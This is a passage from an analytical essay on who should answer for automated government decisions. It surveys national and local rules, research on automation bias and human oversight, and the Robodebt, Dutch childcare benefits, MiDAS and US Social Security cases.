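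Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025 on artificial intelligence allows public administrations to use AI only to support their decisions. A person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for the decision and the procedure. The administration must also make sure that people can find out how the system works and trace its use, and must take technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use it responsibly.

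The word "solely" is a mistake. It is meant to stop officials from blaming the machine, but read literally it also excuses the manager who bought the software and the analyst who designed it. Suppose the caseworker with 210 proposed decisions a day worked in Italy. She would be solely responsible for all of them but have time to check only 21. Under the rule of Flemisch and colleagues, that is too much responsibility unless her employer reduces her workload. An Italian court might avoid this result by treating training and organisation as preconditions for her responsibility, since the same article requires them.

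British guidance from 2021 called for a named person to be responsible and partly covered the condition that people be able to answer for what is automated. As the Finnish Government describes it, each automated process should have an "owner" responsible for managing its risks, and the authority should be able to understand the logic of the system it uses. The guidance was advice rather than law, and it left open whether an owner could refuse the role.

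### Senior approval and human oversight

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sets limits that depend on how much is at stake. It binds most federal departments and covers software that only assists an official as well as software that replaces one. The department answers a questionnaire about the system, and the answers place the system on one of four levels, from level I, where decisions have little impact and are easy to reverse, to level IV, where their effects are very serious and irreversible. At higher levels, the department has to give fuller explanations and obtain more outside review. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

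The directive also requires approval before the riskiest systems can operate. The deputy head, a department's most senior civil servant, approves systems at level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves those at level IV. Either can stop a system from starting by refusing approval, which is the kind of veto the willingness condition requires. But they can approve a system without agreeing to explain its errors later, and a committee of ministers is badly placed to explain an individual result. The directive also doesn't specify what approvers must know about the system, though the questionnaire gives them some information.

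The EU's AI Act focuses more on the people who supervise a system while it runs. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits and some uses in policing, migration and education. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system, including public agencies, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

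These articles nearly state the ability condition as a list of requirements. They do not mention time, although an overseer could argue that "support" includes enough time. Experiments are needed to test whether people who meet the requirements actually keep control. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to most systems that agencies use to make decisions about people, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

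The AI Act and the Finnish reform cover nearly opposite technologies. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, and this is the only kind of software that Finnish agencies may let decide alone. Software that decides Finnish benefit claims can therefore fall outside the AI Act even though it is subject to strict rules on official accountability. The reform does not cover a machine-learning tool that only advises a Finnish official, but the Act may classify that tool as high-risk.

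In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs how federal agencies use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, agencies must test it and assess its impact. They must also monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This duty to stop limits what agencies can automate, but the officer who can waive it works for the agency that wants the system, and the memorandum does not bind the states, which administer many benefits.

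Some local rules are stricter than national ones. In 2024 the German city of Dortmund adopted a guideline on AI for its whole administration, *KI verantwortlich gestalten* ("Shaping AI Responsibly"), which it last updated in June 2026. The guideline lets AI support decisions but not make them autonomously, on the grounds that a machine knows neither consequences nor responsibility. The city may still automate decisions that involve no discretion, within the law, but the guideline advises against using AI for them. The same facts should always lead to the same result, and a language model cannot guarantee this. When the city exercises public authority over citizens, an AI system may not even trigger predefined actions without human monitoring.

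Under Dortmund's AI guideline, whoever checks and releases an AI system's output is responsible for the result. The city assumes that somebody has checked any output that staff adopt, so an overworked official may become responsible for an output she had no time to check. Other parts of the guideline reduce this risk. Staff must remain able to perform their core tasks without AI, and training is meant to teach them to judge the quality of what a system produces. The guideline's bibliography includes Luhmann's 1966 book on automation.

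Dortmund also has a rule for systems that really would decide and act autonomously in some area, such as self-driving vehicles, robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks with the access and permissions that people give them. The guideline states that these systems create serious problems in attributing responsibility, so the city must assess each one separately as soon as it considers using it. Unlike the German, Finnish and French limits, this rule applies because responsibility is unclear, whatever the legal form of the decision or the design of the software. But it only requires an assessment, and the guideline does not specify who makes it or what result would rule a system out.

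### Is anyone asked whether they are willing?

None of these rules requires evidence that the responsible person has really accepted the role. Canada's approvers can refuse, which is one of the conditions for genuine acceptance. The Finnish official who presents a decision to deploy a system can dissent but cannot prevent the launch. In Dortmund, managers may not simply impose AI on their staff and are supposed to work out with them how to use it. But Stadt Dortmund presents this as a condition for benefiting from the technology, and staff who are willing to use a system may still be unwilling to answer for it.

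Lawmakers have a reason not to require that officials be willing to answer for an automated system. In most legal systems, an official who accepts a post accepts whatever duties the law attaches to it. A judge, for example, does not consent to each case. If officials were accountable only for systems they had personally agreed to, they could escape responsibility by saying that nobody had asked them, which would make the Finnish doctrine much weaker.

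This is a good reason not to let officials disown a system that is already running, but it does not rule out asking them before the launch whether they accept responsibility for it. A legislature could add this step without weakening anyone's duties. In Finland, the decision to deploy a system must already describe how the responsible people divide the work. It could also record whether each of them accepted the task. As the law stands, an agency can fulfil its duties by assigning quality control to an employee who asked not to have it.

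## Do officials keep control when they are told to oversee a system?

Canada's directive, the EU's AI Act and Italy's AI law all rely on a person to check what software recommends. Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He found that they assume, without checking, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If reviewers usually miss the software's mistakes, an agency cannot meet the ability condition by appointing a reviewer, however much legal authority that person has.

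### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting software against the evidence, leads to what *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls errors of commission and omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she stops a woman's housing benefit because the software flags an undeclared partner, although the woman has written on the form that the man at her address is her brother. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a real undeclared partner because the software did not flag one. Much of the early research was on pilots and medical staff, and it suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on the software more.

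People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. They may ignore a program after seeing it make mistakes, even when they know it is more accurate than they are.

Automation bias can get worse as software improves, because people rely more on a system that they have seen to be accurate. A caseworker who has checked two hundred decisions and found nothing wrong has learned that checking is a waste of time. She also has a perfectly rational reason to stop intervening. Suppose she notices 80% of the software's mistakes but also wrongly reverses 5% of its correct results. For every 1,000 cases, her reviews have these effects:

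| | Software wrong in 100 cases | Software wrong in 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes she corrects | 80 | 8 |
| Correct results she wrongly reverses | 45 | about 50 |
| Wrong decisions without her | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions with her | 65 | about 52 |

The official prevents about a third of the wrong decisions when she reviews the worse program's results. When she reviews the better program's results with the same skill, there are five times as many wrong decisions as there would be without her. To be of any use with the better program, she would have to wrongly reverse fewer than 1% of its correct results.

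Automation bias means disregarding evidence about the case at hand, so trusting accurate software is not in itself an example of it. But a caseworker who sensibly stops intervening will miss the ten remaining mistakes just as a biased one would. An agency can therefore make fewer mistakes while having weaker human oversight.

### Advice that officials already agree with

Experiments on public decisions have found less blind trust in software than research on pilots might suggest. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three early experiments in the Netherlands, cited in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm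 than the expert.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in their third experiment, which they ran with 1,345 civil servants shortly after a Dutch scandal about discriminatory software. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

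In these experiments, participants did not trust algorithms more than experts. But they may have trusted both too much, so the results do not show that people are good at rejecting bad advice.

Selten and colleagues tested 124 Dutch police officers on a task from their own work. Each officer read up to three fictional reports, of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the offenders. A mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would expect to be right. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the offenders to escape by motorway. Some officers received a recommendation that matched what officers would expect and others one that contradicted it, with or without an explanation.

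When a recommendation came without an explanation, officers' trust in it averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale if it matched their professional judgement and 4.73 if it didn't. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, meaning they favour information that supports what they already think.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because the crimes were fictional and there was no fact about which place would have been better. An officer who distrusted advice to ignore the motorway may have been using her experience. Still, the experiment shows that a reviewer's own judgement affects which recommendations she questions. This protects the public when her judgement is better than the software's, but she is unlikely to correct a mistake she would have made herself.

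A 2019 study of Kentucky bail decisions by Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. The judges kept control over the decisions, and the finding suggests that some used it to treat people unequally.

Selten and colleagues add that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems. Police officers have only recently started using AI and may question it less after ten years of good advice.

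### Clerks who almost never said no

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person a series of questions and chose from fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that the software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

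The government described the software as an advisory tool, and clerks could refuse its choice. But they seem to have done so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions. By Douer and Meyer's measure, this would make the clerks' share of the decision less than a tenth.

A low override rate could mean that reviewers are failing or that the software was usually right. The clerks' reasons for not overriding it are stronger evidence of failure, because they had nothing to do with whether the profile was right. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

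The ministry had also given the clerks contradictory instructions. It wanted them to have the final say, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, and every override made decisions less uniform. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) looks beyond the psychology of individual clerks and finds that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology all influenced how they oversaw the software. Training clerks about automation bias may therefore not solve the problem, since a clerk can understand the bias and still have no time to check.

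### Screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can oversee software comes from a technical fault in a child welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. People there phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide whether to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a program that uses administrative records to predict how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. It displays a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, it also displays a "mandatory" label, and a worker who decides against an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

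The county later discovered that the program had miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction to compare the scores on the screen with those the program should have displayed.

The workers took the program into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

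They did not follow the label blindly either, investigating 66% of all the reports that carried it on screen but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference is modest, but overriding the label took extra effort, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong.

The workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The families they investigated in the first group were also more likely to need help. After an investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for only 15% of the others in that range. These outcomes matter because the corrected score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it would not prove that the workers were right.

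De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations, though they could not test them separately. The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the program misread them. They had time to do so, and they had learned to decide such cases before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that people hired after its introduction would necessarily do as well. Luhmann saw the same danger in the pension offices of the 1960s.

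However, the workers seem to have compensated for the fault without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed it if the program had displayed its inputs. A worker who hears a frightening call and sees a low score can investigate anyway, but she has no reason to conclude that a database query is broken. She can answer for her decision about that family, but somebody else has to compare thousands of scores with the records to answer for the program.

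### Can a reviewer prevent discrimination?

Lawmakers often require human oversight to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether oversight has this effect. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were not officials but make decisions like those in the experiment for a living.

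The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants, who added up numbers as a test of how well they would do a job and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They trained AI models on the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left both out. Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, with advice from a generic model, advice from a fair one, or no advice. The researchers told those who used a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

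The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic models, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic ones. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because professionals overrode the advice to suit their own preferences. The German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals followed the advice in only 55% of cases, so this was not mainly a case of automation bias. Tossing a coin would have produced agreement with a clear recommendation about half the time. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were as likely to follow biased systems as fair ones. Both descriptions are accurate, because the professionals acted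 with plenty of independence but did not use it to remove discrimination.

The participants also had little incentive to make fair choices, because the researchers paid them for how well one of their chosen applicants performed, not for fairness. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of what was fair, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An official whose manager counts how many cases she closes is in much the same position.

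A more recent American experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, found much more deference. Researchers at the University of Washington asked people to choose three of five job candidates for interview, in four rounds. Four of the candidates were equally qualified and differed in race, which participants could infer from names and memberships. Participants received simulated AI advice, with biases based on the researchers' 2024 study of three common AI systems. When the advice favoured one racial group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

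The difference from the European result may be due to the candidates. If they are equally qualified, participants have no other reason to prefer one, so they follow the AI's recommendation. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had heard the calls, and the Dutch officers had experience of robberies. People seem to resist a recommendation when they have their own grounds for an opinion, good or bad, and to accept it when they have none.

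The Polish clerks and Allegheny workers used software that produced a category or a score. A language model can also produce a page of fluent reasons, which gives an official more to check but makes a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Allegheny's good results may therefore not carry over to language models, especially if officials read a model's summary of a file instead of the file.

### Would better support help?

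Defenders of human oversight reply that reviewers fail because agencies support them badly. The evidence is poor for the most popular remedy, an interface that explains each recommendation. Explanations had no significant effect on how much the Dutch officers trusted the advice. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing with retired police officers and lay people, compared explanations in text, in pictures and in both. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. None of the three helped people trust the system to the right degree.

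An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports a similar experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Selten and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice.

An explanation of a system's output helps caseworkers only if they can check it against other information, such as what the claimant says on the phone. A caseworker who has only the explanation will probably find it convincing. Agencies would do better to give staff the original records and time to use them, as Allegheny County did.

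Training has some measured effect. In the Washington experiment, participants' bias fell by 13% if they first took a test that measures unconscious associations. This reduction is useful, but most of the bias remained, and one experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts. In Allegheny, the training that seems to have helped was years of deciding such cases without a score, which an agency can't provide quickly.

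Incentives are more promising. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found less automation bias among people who had to account for their decisions to others. But it matters which decisions they have to account for. The Polish clerks feared trouble if they overrode the software and had much less to fear if they accepted a bad result. If an agency demands reasons only when staff disagree with the software, it teaches them to agree with it. It could instead ask reviewers to justify a random sample of the recommendations they accepted, so that they also risk trouble for approving a bad one.

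Reducing workloads is probably necessary, since nobody can investigate a case in the time it takes to click a button, but it may not be enough. The professionals in the European experiment made only twelve choices each, and giving them more time would have done little to change what they were paid for.

### Evidence before deployment

Green thinks these failures require a different kind of policy. He argues that most people cannot do what oversight policies demand of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty and controversial algorithms look legitimate. An agency can tell critics that an official makes the final decision, which can let both the agency and its vendor avoid accountability. The official is then likely to become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

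He proposes that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, carry out most oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. It would then have to let the public review this case through a democratic process, and could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

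Walter (2023) makes a similar recommendation in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act. He cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations, and concludes that lawmakers should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that case.

Allegheny County's results are compatible with both proposals, though they may look like a counterexample. Neither Green nor Walter needs to claim that oversight always fails. Both put the burden of proof on the agency, and a county with results like Allegheny's could meet it. But another agency could not reasonably cite those results to justify relying on reviewers who see only a score.

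An agency can learn a good deal about how well people will oversee a system before they use it. It can run a trial on old cases whose right answers it knows, insert some wrong recommendations, and count how many the reviewers correct. The trial needs a realistic error rate, because if one recommendation in ten is wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious and catch more than they would in the office. If the real system is wrong in 1% of cases, the agency needs about 3,000 cases to see how reviewers respond to 30 mistakes. This is expensive, but much cheaper than employing hundreds of reviewers for years without knowing whether they achieve anything.

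The trial also has to count the correct recommendations that reviewers reverse, since the caseworker who caught 80% of the mistakes still did more harm than good with the better program. The trial works only for decisions that have right answers, and decisions about hardship may not have them.

Green's second stage, public approval, is harder to defend as a general rule. It makes sense for a program that decides which families to investigate, but a small council could hardly seek it for every piece of software it buys. Public approval also can't replace evidence, because voters and elected members may be just as willing as lawmakers to believe a human reviewer will catch the mistakes.

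### When is a reviewer one in name only?

A reviewer is able to answer for an individual decision if she can get information about the case from outside the software, knows how to decide it herself, has time to do so, and can disagree without being punished. The Allegheny workers come close to this. The Polish clerks had the formal power to disagree but said they had neither the time nor the security to use it, so most were reviewers in name only.

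To tell these two kinds of reviewer apart, an agency needs to check whether a reviewer reverses the software's wrong recommendations much more often than its right ones, and whether she does so equally for everybody. Her overall override rate isn't enough to distinguish them.

Even a good reviewer answers only for the cases she handles. If her files all come from one neighbourhood, she cannot see whether a program produces harsher results there than elsewhere. The Allegheny workers could correct hundreds of scores without learning that the program was broken. Somebody with access to all the results has to look for such patterns and be able to stop the system.

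If an agency finds that its reviewers cannot do their job and it cannot fix this, it should stop calling the decisions human and treat them as automated. This would give the people affected whatever protection the law provides against automated decisions. It would also make clear that the head of the agency, rather than the clerk who approved the decisions, has to answer for the results.

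## Would the principle have prevented the best-known failures?

The principle can be tested on automated systems whose results are already known. For each system, the questions are what the agency automated, who could have detected the errors, who had accepted responsibility, and who answered afterwards. Three of the systems below failed badly, and the fourth has worked fairly well for decades. The fourth is included as a check on hindsight, because after a disaster it is easy to conclude that nobody could have answered for the system.

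### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. The press called the scheme Robodebt. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, but the department had only an annual total from the tax office to compare it with. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, the software divided the annual total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that her report was correct, and demanded money back if she couldn't.

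Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year and receives A$500 in benefits each fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. For simplicity, assume benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

| While she was on benefits | Correct figure | Figure based on averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
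| Reduction in her benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The student reported everything truthfully, but the department demands 90% of the A$6,500 she received. Averaging also understates her income in the months when she had a job, but this doesn't offset the other error, because she received no benefits then. Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount all year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later public inquiry, explains that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

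Before Robodebt, an officer usually tried to contact the person and looked for evidence from other sources, and used an average only as a last resort. The new system used the average for anyone who did not respond, without an officer first looking for evidence. The department planned 866,857 interventions and expected to save about A$1 billion. At the officers' previous rate of roughly 20,000 investigations a year, these would have taken more than 40 years, so the savings depended on leaving out the officer's check. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". But an officer who used an average could also create a false debt, so keeping the old checks would have reduced the errors without eliminating them.

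Anyone who had worked irregular hours could see the fault without understanding software. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, also received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". There is no evidence that it passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time. That department asked for legal advice three times in 2015, but SBS News reports that it never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. Together, the two departments knew enough to stop the scheme, but they did not work as one body that could answer for it.

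In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, received a document saying the proposal would require a change in the law. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

Several people had formally accepted responsibility by then. Australia's Cabinet rules made ministers responsible for the accuracy of the advice they presented, and ministers treated a department head's approval as a guarantee that the proposal disclosed every problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, concluded that Morrison should have asked why the legal problem had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, noting that the scheme was one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio and that ministers lacked the time and, in most cases,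 the ability to re-examine whether a proposal needed legislation.

This may clear Morrison of personal fault, but it also means he could not answer for the scheme when he presented it. He accepted responsibility without being informed, so his acceptance also fails the tests of willingness.

Complaints after the launch stopped the scheme only briefly. The department paused it in January 2017, but in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that it complied with the law. A senior official had misled the Ombudsman's office. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected averaging in many cases while the scheme continued. The legal scholar Terry Carney, in a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), estimates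 that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. The right to appeal therefore did little to make the department answer for the method, even when appeals succeeded. The government stopped relying on averages alone only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

Under a 2020 settlement, the Australian government agreed to repay more than A$720 million it had wrongly collected, drop demands for another A$400 million, and pay A$112 million in compensation to 400,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A court approved this in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement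 approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. The total cost to the government exceeds A$2.4 billion, more than twice the savings it had expected. The Royal Commission also linked the scheme to at least three suicides, which compensation cannot undo.

It took even longer to establish who was personally at fault. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Social Services about averaging, and in 2017 Serena Wilson of Social Services had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions made during its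 investigation would be inadmissible in a criminal court.

Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the Commission for questioning 39 witnesses in private. The Commission responded to such criticism in its findings, arguing that public hearings could prejudice a trial and unfairly damage reputations. All six people had already given evidence to the Royal Commission, so the public got some explanation from them, but it came years after the debts and only because a new government set up an inquiry.

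### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority ruined many families by demanding that they repay childcare benefits, often for minor mistakes in their paperwork. It harmed tens of thousands of parents before changing course in 2019. The algorithm, the law and the officials contributed to the scandal in different ways, though people often describe it as a failure of an algorithm.

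In 2013 the tax authority introduced a risk model that scored applications for benefits and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official got no information about why an application had scored high. The model thus influenced whom the authority investigated, but it did not decide how much anyone had to repay.

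The amounts were so large because of how the authority interpreted the law. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority took back the entire benefit. Say a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000. A mother who could prove only €1,700 of her €2,000 share would have to repay all €10,000 because of the missing €300. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reduce the benefit in proportion.

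Officials made the effects worse. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. Staff also refused payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

The risk model fails the ability condition because the officials who acted on a score could not explain it. The principle would have required the authority to choose a simpler model or stop using scores. That would have prevented some of the discrimination, but it would not have helped the 300 families, because the fraud team had selected them itself. Any parent who came to the authority's attention another way would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

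People inside the authority could see that something was wrong. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote a memo criticising its treatment of the 300 families and recommending compensation, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office, so resigning did little harm to his career. The state offered victims at least €30,000 each, but parents waited years for an explanation of what had happened to them.

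### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system cost US$47 million and ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. Because of a fault in importing data, it often accused people of fraud based on incomplete information.

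MiDAS also made a mistake similar to Robodebt's, because it could spread a person's earnings over three months even if she had earned them in a few weeks. When the figures did not match, it sent her a questionnaire, sometimes through an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply in time, the system could find her guilty of fraud. She then owed the benefits, interest and a penalty of four times the amount.

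Two similar error rates for MiDAS measure different things. According to the Associated Press (2017), a state review found that 93% of the computer's fraud determinations were wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports an error rate of 92%, based on an auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud. The appeals figure is weaker evidence because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, but the state review of the computer's decisions confirms that the error rate was that high.

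A wider review in 2017 found that 44% of the fraud findings in which staff had played some part were also wrong. Human involvement is associated with far fewer errors, although the cases may have differed in other ways. But a process that gets nearly half of its fraud findings wrong still fails the ability condition, even when staff take part.

The people MiDAS accused were the most likely to detect its mistakes, since they knew when they had worked. But the auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given them adequate notice, so many could not appeal in time. The agency could have checked a sample of cases itself before imposing any penalties. At an error rate of 93%, a sample of 20 would probably have included about 19 false accusations. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency did not say until autumn 2015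 that employees would start double-checking the results.

Claimants sued in 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not decide until 2022, by four votes to three, that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then agreed to a US$20 million settlement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) announced the replacement of an "antiquated Snyder-era technology system", referring to the governor in office when MiDAS started. The phrase may be accurate, but it blames a previous administration for software that the new one had kept using for almost five years.

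### A system that mostly works

The US Social Security Administration has used computers since the 1950s. Its software calculates retirement pensions from workers' recorded earnings, recalculates them when a pensioner keeps working, and raises them every year with inflation. An official could work out a disputed pension by hand. A worker can check her earnings record and request a correction before she retires.

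The agency also checks a random sample of payments each year by interviewing recipients and verifying the facts again, so it can find errors that nobody has complained about. Its inspector general reported in 2024 that the agency made nearly US$72 billion in improper payments, mostly overpayments, from 2015 to 2022. This was 0.84% of everything it paid. The total includes disability benefits, which require much more human judgement, and a means-tested benefit with a much higher error rate, so the retirement system alone is probably more accurate.

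Someone who disagrees with a Social Security decision can ask an official to reconsider it and then request a hearing before a judge. The head of the agency reports the error figures to Congress. She accepts this duty by taking the post, rather than by approving each program, so Social Security is better evidence for the ability condition than for the willingness condition.

Even this system can cause hardship, because it recovers overpayments by reducing later benefits. In 2024 the agency lowered the usual reduction from 100% of the monthly benefit to 10%, and in 2025 it raised the rate to 50%. Someone with a pension of US$1,500 would lose US$150 a month at the 10% rate and US$750 at the 50% rate, though the software and its mistakes can be identical in both cases.

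Calculating a pension is easier than finding out who has concealed earnings, so the Social Security example does not show that accountability would have made Robodebt or MiDAS accurate. Carney offers a closer comparison with Sweden's student aid programme, which also had to deal with income that varied over the year, but whose case officers explained the problem to students and let them correct wrong information immediately. He gives no error figures, so it is unclear how much this helped. He also argues that automation itself was not the problem with Robodebt, and that earlier automation in Australia had protected claimants from worse errors as the benefits agency lost experienced staff.

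### Would the principle have stopped them?

The principle would have stopped MiDAS in the form in which it ran. The agency made accusations without the data needed to justify them, and a small test would have revealed this. The principle would also have stopped the Dutch risk model unless the tax authority had made the model's scores explainable.

Robodebt is a harder test because its calculation was simple. It would have met the ability condition if that required only that somebody understand the software. An official could tell the student in the example how the software had calculated that she owed A$5,850 for months in which she earned nothing. But the official could not give her a lawful reason for the debt, because the law required the department to use her income in each fortnight. The condition must therefore also require that somebody be able to justify the result to the person affected,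 and Robodebt does not meet that requirement.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission similarly thinks that if anyone had obtained competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet committee considered the scheme, it would very likely have gone ahead only with new legislation, or not at all. It recommends no new safeguards because the Royal Commission had already proposed requiring such advice and the government has adopted that proposal. Under the principle, the official who accepted responsibility would have needed this advice anyway, along with a comparison of some averaged debts with people's payslips.

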